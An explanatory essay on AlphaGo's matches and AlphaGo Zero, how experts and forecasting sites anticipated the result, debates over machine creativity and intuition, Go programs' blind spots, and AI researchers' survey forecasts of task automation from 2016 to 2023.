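AlphaGo played Fan Hui in private in October 2015 and won all five formal games. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games, which allowed less time per move. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, along with a match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo won the first three games in Seoul that March, and its 37th move in one of them became famous. Lee won the fourth game (Google, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016), and AlphaGo won the fifth to take the match 4–1. A later version called Master won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

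A short match is weak evidence about who is stronger, since even an equal opponent would win three games in a row one time in eight. Elo ratings allow a better estimate. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

A gap of 200 points gives 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−0.5</sup>) = 1 / 1.316, or about 76%. The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate ratings from results.

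*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017 by comparing playing strengths. That October, a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May, which corresponds to a gap of about 363 Elo points. Even if Ke Jie had been 363 points stronger than the May version and had lost to it through bad luck, the new version would have been his equal.

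### What AlphaGo Zero left out

The new version was AlphaGo Zero. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list what DeepMind had removed:

- It learned from no human games and began by playing at random.
- Its only input was the position of the stones. Earlier versions also received some features that people had designed.
- One network did the work of both the policy network and the value network.
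- It played no quick games to the end and relied on the network alone to score positions.

DeepMind kept the tree search and used it to train the network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the search usually finds better moves than the network suggests by itself. The network was therefore trained to predict which moves the search would favor and who would win each game. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

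After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it won a match between them by 100 games to 0. A longer run of 40 days produced the version that beat Master 89–11. DeepMind rated the programs by having them play each other with five seconds per move:

| Version | Best-known result | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
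| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 48 of Google's own AI chips | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online | 4 of Google's own AI chips | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 89–11 against Master | 4 of Google's own AI chips | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, without any search. That is close to the rating of the version that beat Fan Hui, so a network can play at about a professional's level without looking ahead. Search still added more than 2,000 points. The people who called search worthless for Go had only seen it combined with poor judgement of positions.

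AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, capture sequences that can run across the whole board, but the program learned them only late in training. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero fits Susskind's account of automation better than Autor's, because it had no human games from which to infer the rules people follow.

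AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day training run. A person playing five games a day would need almost 2,700 years to play that many. In a later survey, AI researchers estimated when a program would play Go well after only as many games as a human expert has played.

### Was the win a decade early?

In Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), DeepMind told the public that experts had expected a win over a professional to take at least another ten years. Silver and colleagues wrote much the same in their paper on the Fan Hui match and cited three sources. Two were surveys of computer game-playing from 2000 and 2002, too old to show what anyone expected in 2015. The third was the Wired article with Coulom's guess.

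Specialists were surprised. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, Fotland called the leap in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented". In Conn's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". But people who describe their expectations after the event may misremember them, and they rarely say which year they had expected.

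Brundage knew of no rigorous poll of experts on how far off Go was. Before AlphaGo's result came out, he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic, and Bowling had predicted it would take five years at most. About a year earlier, a group of game-AI specialists had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large company could speed up progress.

Brundage also thought the size of the leap had been exaggerated. Other programs had recently improved by adding neural networks. One from Facebook, built by one or two people, had gained two or three dan in a few months, and an experimental version of the program Zen had briefly reached 7 dan, near the top of the amateur scale. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on its project, far more than any earlier Go team.

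AlphaGo also ran on far more hardware than earlier programs. The largest version DeepMind tested used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, and the version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Brundage pointed out that hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent is expected to win 99% of their games. He estimated that AlphaGo with a single graphics chip would have been only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs.

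The results in DeepMind's paper support only part of this argument. The multi-machine version of AlphaGo had more than 20 times as many chips as the single-machine version but won only 77% of the games between them, a gap of about 210 rating points. Most of the gain from adding chips therefore came at low chip counts, and a single machine with eight graphics chips was enough to win 494 of 495 games against other programs. Facebook's program could use 64 graphics chips, but Brundage could not compare it with AlphaGo on equal terms because Facebook had taken it offline.

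Another comparison leaves out search, which accounts for most of the computing done during a game. Playing without search, the best earlier network of this kind had won 11% of its games against Pachi, a strong free program, while AlphaGo's policy network won 85%. The difference is worth about 660 Elo points and came from better training, which also takes hardware. AlphaGo Zero played on four chips, but DeepMind would have needed about 1,500 machines to finish the program's practice games in three days if each machine played one game at a time, at 0.4 seconds a move and 200 moves a game.

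Brundage doubted that anyone who extrapolated from past progress would have put the win ten or more years away. Bostrom had done roughly that in 2014, before the following year's improvements. AlphaGo's win can fairly be called a decade early by Coulom's or Bostrom's forecast, but it was on time by Bowling's and Hsu's and slightly late by Yamashita's. Many specialists were surprised, but the evidence doesn't show that they had agreed on a date.

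### How expectations moved before the Lee match

Forecasting websites recorded probabilities at the time, so this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015), a Metaculus user, posted the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*. Fan Hui had already lost, but nobody outside DeepMind's circle knew. The forecast probability started at about 20% and had risen to 90% by the time the question closed, after DeepMind had announced the Fan Hui result and the coming match with Lee.

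Experts still disagreed about whether AlphaGo could beat Lee. Fotland and the Alberta computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer predicted that Lee would win. The AI researcher Stuart Russell was less sure. He noted that Lee was considerably stronger than Fan Hui, but that Fan Hui had not won any formal games against AlphaGo, so nobody knew how much stronger AlphaGo was.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, opened the question *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* on 2 February 2016, and it drew 571 forecasters. A week later, the site's forecasters made AlphaGo the favourite. On 8 March, the day before the first game, they gave it a 65% chance of winning, and Metaculus users gave it 64%. Both figures had been fairly stable for a month.

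On Good Judgment Open, a superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects) gave AlphaGo only a 10% chance of beating Lee, and later 5%. He reasoned that Fan Hui would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had won two informal games against AlphaGo. Chess computers had needed nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, while AlphaGo had five months. A professional who had studied the Fan Hui games also thought the program would stop improving if it played mostly against itself. Another participant objected that DeepMind would hardly have offered a million-dollar prize and chosen such an early date if it expected to lose. The superforecaster replied that he didn't want to read too much into the company's actions.

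The objection was good because DeepMind knew how fast AlphaGo was improving. By DeepMind's own ratings, the program gained about 600 points between the two matches. The comparison with chess failed because chess programs of that time had mostly improved through faster hardware, while AlphaGo could also improve through more training. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, the superforecaster's 5% scored (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90 and the crowd's 65% scored (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12. One match is little evidence of either forecaster's general skill.

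Brundage started from the ratings DeepMind had published for AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds per move. He extended the trend to the equivalent of five minutes per move and got a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. He also expected further improvements to the program, so he gave it "a very good chance" of winning. AlphaGo's win does not show that his trend line was right, because DeepMind had also improved the program.

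Forecasters' opinion then swung toward AlphaGo. With three games left, Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave Lee a 25% chance of winning at least one, or about 9% per game. Lee won the fourth game. By January 2017, Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) put the probability of a human win at 1%, and no human beat AlphaGo that year.

### A jump or a trend?

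In 2021 AlphaGo became an example in a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who write about the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky thinks AI abilities may improve suddenly. Christiano expects progress to be fast but mostly continuous, with weaker versions of each important ability appearing first. If Yudkowsky is right, past trends would provide little warning of dangerous systems.

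Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and that he had bet money against AlphaGo and lost. A reader checked the records and found figures of 65% and 64%. Yudkowsky replied that those came from sites open to anyone, and that he had meant superforecasters in particular. One superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, which fits his memory, but one person's estimate doesn't show what the group thought.

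The rise from 20% to 90% on the earlier Metaculus question is better evidence of surprise, and it suggests the surprise came with the Fan Hui announcement rather than the Lee match. It is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the question covered only 2016, and someone who expected a win in 2018 would also have given a low probability.

The two sides disagree partly because they measure different things. The strength of the best Go program rose abruptly over time, from strong amateur in 2014 to better than any human by 2017. The change looks gradual over the longer period Grace considers, because programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. But they covered the last and hardest part in about three years. Relative to the money, hardware and staff involved, the rise was less abrupt, because DeepMind put far more of each into Go than anyone had before.

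This fits Christiano's view that sudden gains are most likely where few people have been working on a problem. Very small teams wrote most Go programs until a large company took an interest. If many well-funded groups had already been competing, one of them would probably have first built a program stronger than Crazy Stone but weaker than AlphaGo. On this reading, AlphaGo is poor evidence about progress in fields that already attract heavy investment.

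But this explanation would have been harder to use in advance. To forecast AlphaGo from its inputs, an outsider would have had to know how many people and chips DeepMind was using and how much they would help. Some clues were public, such as the networks that could already win a few games without search, but DeepMind kept the most useful clue, the match against Fan Hui, private for more than three months.

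## How players, the press and scholars interpreted AlphaGo's win

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, people who had thought Go required intuition could conclude either that a machine now had it or that the game had never required it. Much of the argument was about two moves, one by AlphaGo and one by Lee.

### Moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one to press it towards the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, unusually far from the edge for such a move. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Fan Hui called the move strange but beautiful, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google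 DeepMind Challenge Match*.

Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply to AlphaGo's move, Dean (2026) notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. He had stepped out to smoke before AlphaGo played it, but some studies say he left afterward, as if the move had shaken him. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, credits the researcher Sormani with correcting this account.

Google used the policy network to estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played the move. A player choosing at random among 250 legal moves would be 40 times as likely to play it.

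The figure measures how unlikely a person was to play this particular move, but people could still play moves that unlikely fairly often. Suppose 200 of the 250 legal moves each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. A person would then choose one of them 2% of the time, or about twice in a game where each player makes 100 moves. Unlike most of those moves, move 37 was good.

Chris Maddison, who worked on AlphaGo, told the University of Toronto that the search can override the network's human-like preferences if it finds something better. The search gives each move a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the network assigns to the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A natural-looking move with a probability of 0.40 starts with a far larger bonus than one with a probability of 0.0001, but after 3,999 tries its bonus has fallen to 0.40 / 4,000 = 0.0001,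 the same as that of the unlikely move if the search has never tried it. If the two otherwise look equally good, the search will then start to examine the unlikely one. AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions a second, according to Hassabis in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, so it had time to try a move thousands of times.

Lee's 78th move in the fourth game also had a probability of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had been winning when Lee placed a stone next to the centre of the board. The program made a mistake on its next move and eventually resigned. Go players named Lee's move "God's Touch". AlphaGo had found move 37 despite its low probability, but the low probability of Lee's move probably hurt the program, because its search would have hardly examined that move before Lee played it. Maddison was more cautious and said it was hard to tell which weakness had caused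 the loss.

Lee has been modest about his win. When he retired in 2019, he told a news agency that it was probably due to a bug, CNN (2019) reported, and in 2020 he credited luck, according to Kim, in *Lee Sedol*. In his memoir, as described in The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he says he meant the most celebrated human move of the match to cause a calculation error, and would not have played it against a person. He felt that he had cheated, and played the fifth game without trying to trick AlphaGo.

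### What Lee said about creativity

The day before the match, Lee said it would be hard for AI to catch up with human intuition. But he had just heard an explanation of AlphaGo's algorithm, and he added that it "may have acquired human intuition to some extent", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. Learning how the machine worked made him give it more credit, which is the reverse of the AI effect.

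Choe (2016) reported that at the press conference after the match, Lee Sedol said, "It made me question human creativity," and wondered whether the moves he had always known were the right ones. He also said he did not feel that AlphaGo was necessarily better than him. He said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until he saw move 37 and decided, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

In *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), a piece for Google's blog, he argued that Go has so many possible positions that AlphaGo "has to be creative, not just calculative". That doesn't follow, since chess also has far too many positions for a machine to go through, and Deep Blue won mainly by calculating.

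Lee has been less positive about the programs' effect on Go. In Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he complained that AlphaGo had no rhythm and compared learning from AI to looking at the answer sheet. Later in 2024, he said people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, but much of this had disappeared since AI came (The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*). In his memoir, he acknowledges that AlphaGo found moves people hadn't considered because of convention, but he calls Go after AlphaGo a game with "a predetermined answer".

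At a Google event in Seoul in April 2026, around the tenth anniversary of the match, Lee Sedol again praised AlphaGo. He said he had taken pride in his creative play, and that the program had made him realise "how limited my perspective was" (Asia Economy's *Lee Sedol*). That July he told business leaders that "conviction, philosophy and narrative are things only humans have", a list that did not include creativity (Jo, 2026, *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo*).

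Some of Lee's most generous remarks come from Google's events and publications, so they deserve less weight than the memoir. But he had already questioned human creativity at the 2016 press conference, and even in the memoir he credits AlphaGo with new ideas. He seems to believe both that AlphaGo was creative and that it made the game less creative for people.

Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, has been more guarded about AI creativity than one might expect. In his anniversary essay of March 2026, he called move 37 "a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box", but wrote that true invention would require a system to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. He thus raised the standard after his own company's machine had succeeded, which is usually what sceptics do, and hardly any professional Go player would meet the new standard. A month later in Seoul, he said that move 37 had demonstrated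 that AI can show creativity (The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match*). The two statements are compatible if creativity comes in degrees.

### The press and the scholars

In January 2016, after AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui but before its match with Lee, a Nature editorial announced "an intuitive computer". It defined intuition as "thinking without thinking" and warned that people would hardly be able to check such a machine's decisions, so intuitive machines "will demand faith". After the first game against Lee, The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player* contrasted Deep Blue's brute force with AlphaGo's victory, which it said showed that AI could "mimic human reasoning and intuition".

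In *Deep new*, Bory (2019) compared how IBM, DeepMind and the media portrayed the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches, drawing on newspapers, specialist magazines, biographies, live broadcasts and documentaries. IBM and the broadcasters presented the 1997 match as a struggle between humankind and an obscure, humanlike hardware player. In 2016, DeepMind and the media described a fruitful collaboration with transparent software that did not play like a person. Bory concludes that AI companies use competition and spectacle to make their products seem new, and that talk of beauty and trust can affect how readily people accept them.

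Bory's account interprets selected material rather than counting how often each theme appeared, and its contrast between Deep Blue and AlphaGo may be too neat. Van Gelder remembered IBM presenting Deep Blue as an idiot savant, which does not fit the idea that it was portrayed as humanlike. Minocher objects that AlphaGo also relied heavily on hardware, that nobody outside DeepMind could examine it, and that much of the coverage still pitted man against machine. The first two objections concern the program itself, so they do not refute Bory's account of how DeepMind described it. If Bory and Minocher are both right, DeepMind promoted AlphaGo as transparent even though outsiders could not inspect it.

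Researchers who compared Chinese and American news coverage, using both counts and close reading, found that the Chinese press was more likely to present AlphaGo as unthreatening. They attributed this to cultural differences and to the two countries' different understandings of Go. Their results describe what journalists wrote, which may differ from what readers believed.

Minocher studied players instead of journalists. The material included 837 posts from 2016 to 2020 with "AlphaGo" in the title on r/baduk, an online Go forum, along with the American Go Association's monthly newsletters and DeepMind's papers and blog posts. Minocher sorted these by theme and interpreted how the arguments developed.

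The players reacted more calmly than Nature did. Many thought Fan Hui was not an important test and doubted that AlphaGo would beat Lee. One asked, "What can AlphaGo do for the game?" The most popular reply suggested using it to analyse endgames, create practice problems and help amateurs review their games. Others insisted that even a program better than every human would not have "solved" Go, because it would only be the best player available. The Korean Baduk Association gave AlphaGo an honorary 9 dan, the highest rank, only after the match with Lee, when professionals had already published many analyses of its games. Minocher takes this as a reply to Nature, because the players had accepted the program on evidence rather than faith.

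The forum was mostly American and in English, and people who start threads about AlphaGo are probably more interested in computers than the average player. The study therefore provides little evidence of how most Korean or Chinese professionals reacted. It does show that many players cared more about whether they could learn from the machine than about whether it had intuition.

### Governments and the growth of a legend

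In April 2026 Hassabis signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry and agreed with President Lee Jae Myung to open a Google AI campus in Seoul, the first outside the United Kingdom. These agreements came ten years after the match, and their timing does not prove that AlphaGo caused them. China's national Go association helped organise the 2017 event at which AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, but the association is a sporting body and its cooperation was not a national AI policy.

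Some claims about the match have grown as people have repeated them. Hassabis said in Seoul that the modern era of AI had begun there, but Google mentioned in its 2016 report on the match that it was already using deep neural networks to recognise images and speech and to rank search results. Google now gives the audience as more than 200 million people. Its 2016 report also gave a figure of 200 million, but for page views of a hashtag on a Chinese social network, and put the live audience in China in the tens of millions. The two figures are easy to confuse, though the larger audience figure may have another source.

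### How human play changed

Players could not use AlphaGo because DeepMind never released it. In October 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto proposed building an open version of AlphaGo Zero. His computer took about 9.3 seconds per practice move, so at 200 moves a game, it would have taken about 1,700 years to play the 29 million games DeepMind had generated. He asked volunteers to share the work. By February 2021 their computers had played more than 21 million practice games, and the resulting program, Leela Zero, was stronger than any human.

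Minocher describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues (2021), who used Go programs to study 1.3 million moves by professional players. The researchers compared professionals who had access to Go programs with South Koreans who had none during compulsory military service. Only the players with access began to choose significantly better moves. They improved after open-source programs let them see how the machine evaluated possible moves, not after DeepMind had shown them only AlphaGo's moves.

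The comparison group makes this better evidence than a rise in quality after 2016 alone, which might have had other causes. Military service may also reduce players' practice time, but that was true before the programs appeared, so it cannot easily explain why only the players with access improved when they did.

A player can make better moves by copying, without becoming more original. Lee believes this is largely what happened, and says in his memoir that Go is now mostly about how closely a player studies AI. One forum user offered chess as a counterexample, noting that its two best programs had extremely different styles. That suggests there may be several good ways to play, but it does not show that people who train with the same program will find them.

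In a July 2026 lecture, Lee said AI had widened the gap between professionals because the best players were better at using it, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). This is an experienced player's impression, which the natural experiment did not test.

### Intuition, memory or only a word

If intuition means quick judgement without calculation, AlphaGo's networks had something like it. The AI researcher Stuart Russell pointed out in *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) that AlphaGo was better than all its predecessors even with search turned off. AlphaGo Zero's network later played at about professional level without looking ahead.

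But move 37, the usual example of machine intuition, fits this reading poorly. The policy network gave the move a very low probability. AlphaGo played it because its search examined the positions that would follow, and the value network scored them well. If the program showed intuition here, it was in evaluating positions rather than in suggesting moves.

Other observers see only mathematics and computing power in AlphaGo's win. Minocher cites several scholars who think DeepMind's publicity inflated the achievement. Dean, who teaches about AlphaGo at Cornell, says it was built from fairly standard pieces and basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called it "a very, very simple program". On this view, AlphaGo is a large statistical memory combined with search.

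AlphaGo did search, but "memory" is a poor description of the rest of what it did. It chose a move that people almost never play, and recalling human games would not have led it to that move. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and played better. It did learn from games against itself, but people also learn from practice, and nobody calls a professional's judgement a memory of old games. The program's simplicity doesn't settle the question either, because its designers could explain how it learned and searched but could not read the reasons for a move from the millions of numbers in its networks.

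A more sceptical suggestion is that people had only ever used "intuition" for what they could not explain. That would fit Good's view that Go's principles were mysterious, and it would explain why Nature used the word for a machine whose decisions people could hardly check. It fits Lee's case less well, because he credited AlphaGo with some intuition after someone had explained the program to him.

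It also leaves out the research on pattern recognition in chess players. Intuition in the sense of pattern recognition is a real ability, and a network trained to pick out promising moves does part of the same job. The experts who said that Go required intuition were largely right in this sense, but they were wrong to assume that computers would lack it for a long time. After Deep Blue, Hofstadter had decided that chess did not require thought, whereas after AlphaGo, Lee and Nature kept their high opinion of Go and raised their opinion of the machine.

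### The programs' blind spots

In 2023 Wang and colleagues, whom Minocher cites, showed that the best Go programs had blind spots and lost to a strategy that even a human amateur could counter. Amateurs have also beaten superhuman programs by playing in unusual ways.

This counts against the idea that the programs have human intuition, because a strong player would see a danger that is obvious to an amateur. People have blind spots too, but a professional who lost that way would be on guard in the next game. AlphaGo could not learn that quickly. Before the match with Lee, Hassabis said it would not improve between games because it needed several thousand games to learn anything.

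Statistical learning combined with search better explains the blind spots. A program trained against itself rarely encounters strategies that good players avoid, so its networks may misjudge the resulting positions. Searching further may not help much, because the same networks guide the search and evaluate the positions it reaches.

The blind spots also suggest that "intuition" was more than a word for the unexplained. Human players could recognise trouble in strange positions, an ability that ordinary games between strong opponents hardly tested. A program could therefore beat every champion and still lack part of what the word referred to.

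Even the best players now need a head start to exploit the programs' weaknesses in a formal match. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, played three games against KataGo, widely considered the strongest program, starting with two extra stones on the board. He lost the first game (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second with a strategy he had spent more than a month preparing (정, 2026, *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*), and then won the series. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described him as the first human to defeat KataGo. But amateurs had already beaten superhuman programs, and his result would have been much more surprising without the two extra stones.

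## Researchers' dated forecasts for 32 tasks, from 2016 to 2026

Players, journalists and scholars argued about what AlphaGo's win meant, but few said what they expected machines to do next, or by when. AI researchers did so in a survey that ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, starting about seven weeks after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that they contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015 and that 352 replied.

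Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks, from playing the video game Angry Birds to doing research mathematics. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year. Each researcher saw only a few tasks, so between 24 and 52 people forecast a date for each one. They were also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

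### From three answers to one date

Each researcher gave three points for each task. Some said how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the probability of success within three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues turned these answers into one date in three steps:

1. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. This curve rises from 0% today towards 100%, and two numbers set its shape and scale. A computer chose the two numbers that brought the curve closest to the answers.
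2. They averaged everyone's curves, year by year.
3. They took the year in which the average reached 50% as the pooled 50% year.

Averaging researchers' probabilities can produce a date that none of them would have named. Suppose three researchers think a task has a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance of being feasible within 20 years. The average is 50%, so the pooled date is 20 years away. But the dates by which each researcher gives the task a 50% chance might be 8, 25 and 60 years away, with a median of 25 and an average of 31.

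Other ways of pooling the answers give different dates. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers by taking the median of each of the two numbers that define each curve, which reduces the influence of extreme answers. The date for writing a best-seller moved from 2049 to 2059, the date for beating professional testers at every Atari game from about 2025 to 2033, and the date for HLMI from 2061 to 2058. Both methods assume that the chance eventually approaches 100%, so neither can properly represent someone who thinks a task may never be feasible.

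The table gives some of the dates from the original method.

| Task | Researchers asked | Years until a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 39 | 3 | 2019 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 37 | 3.6 | 2020 |
| Fold laundry like a clothing-shop employee | 30 | 5.6 | 2022 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players half the time | 24 | 6 | 2022 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 42 | 8 | 2024 |
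| Write a high-grade school history essay | 42 | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Compose a Top 40 pop song | 38 | 11.4 | 2027 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 42 | 17.6 | 2034 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 27 | 33 | 2049 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 45 | 33.8 | 2050 |
| Find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 31 | 43.4 | 2059 |

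The pooled forecast was that machines would be able to do 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years. It put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away, with a 10% chance of it arriving by 2025.

AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, so the Go question asked when a machine would beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. Researchers were told that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, about 2,000 times the 50,000 that Lee had probably played in his life. They expected machines to take until 2034 to meet this condition. The test was stricter, but it did not diminish AlphaGo's win, because learning from few examples is a separate ability that AlphaGo did not have.

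### Asking again in 2019, 2022 and 2023

Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in late 2019. The 296 in their main sample gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, compared with 2058 when Zhang's team pooled the 2016 answers in the same way. However, the team had loosened the definition to machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier target should have produced an earlier date, so researchers may have become slightly more pessimistic.

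They also asked the 2016 respondents the original HLMI question again and got usable answers from 49 of them. This group's pooled date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that three more years of progress had led them to expect HLMI sooner.

Researchers in the main sample were more optimistic about individual tasks, and gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 than the 2016 researchers had. The date for writing a best-seller moved about 25 years earlier, and the date for the Putnam contest 29 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent progress in language programs may explain the change for the best-seller. They also asked when someone would achieve each task and make it public, instead of when it would be feasible. This stricter wording should have produced later dates, so the earlier ones are good evidence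 that opinion had changed.

The next two surveys used almost the same questions as the 2016 survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew 738 responses between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The October 2023 survey reached authors from six publication venues instead of two and drew 2,778 responses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published both sets of results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They also asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

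| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a larger change than chance would easily explain. Inviting authors from four more venues did not cause the change either. In 2023, their dates were only about three months from those given by authors from the two original conferences.

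Forecasts for most individual tasks moved later, which seems odd given that researchers expected machines to do everything sooner. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates and three had earlier ones. The three were writing a best-seller, the Putnam contest and research mathematics, which the 2016 researchers had put furthest off.

Part of the explanation is that nobody can forecast a date in the past. The dates forecast in 2016 for Angry Birds, poker, laundry and StarCraft had all passed before October 2023, so they could only move later. The dates for another six tasks could move earlier by less than two years. The count of 15 is therefore weak evidence of whether researchers had become more pessimistic. Between 2022 and 2023, when this limit mattered less, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year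 earlier.

### The same event, 17 or 34 years away

The two ways of asking for the three points should give the same answer. Someone who says the chance will reach 50% in ten years should also put the chance within ten years at 50%. Levermore (2023), writing for the research group Rethink Priorities, gives the Top 40 song as an example where the answers differed. In 2016, researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of ten years, but those asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of only 27.5%.

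The survey's forecasts depend on the wording of its questions. In *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?*, Grace (2017) reports that the median researcher expected 28 of the 32 tasks to be automated within ten years under one wording and 16 under the other. In 2023, researchers who gave years for fixed probabilities put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019 and say nobody yet knows which wording produces better forecasts.

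The forecast still got shorter between 2022 and 2023, since even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. But the answers to the two wordings differed by 17 years, more than the 13-year fall between the surveys, so the calendar date itself deserves little trust.

Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. By 2023, the Asian group expected it only 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The 2016 forecasts did not clearly differ by seniority or citation count.

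The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to justify. The forecast date for FAOL was 69 years later than the one for HLMI in the 2023 survey, and 104 years later in the 2022 survey. But occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues do not know why researchers gave a later date for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before dating FAOL, researchers had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be automated especially late and date that too. Someone who has just said that one occupation is a century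 from automation is unlikely to give an earlier date for all occupations. If the order of the questions explains the gap, the FAOL date may be better considered, because people chose it after thinking about the hardest cases. It could equally be too late, because the sequence encourages people to space out their answers.

In 2023, when AI researchers named the occupations likely to be automated last, they most often chose work like their own. Computing and mathematics received 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39. In 2016, researchers had put the automation of AI research 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had studied, and surgery 31 to 46 years away. Duckworth and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern when their experts rated tasks that need programming as hard to automate.

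People in the same line of work have since given very different answers. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the staff at the AI company Anthropic thought AI would be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of American workers said this about their own jobs. Anthropic's staff are not typical AI researchers, and 80% of today's work is less than a whole occupation. Still, the contrast with 2023 makes it doubtful that people in computing know from experience that their work is unusually hard to automate.

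### How well did the 2016 forecasts do?

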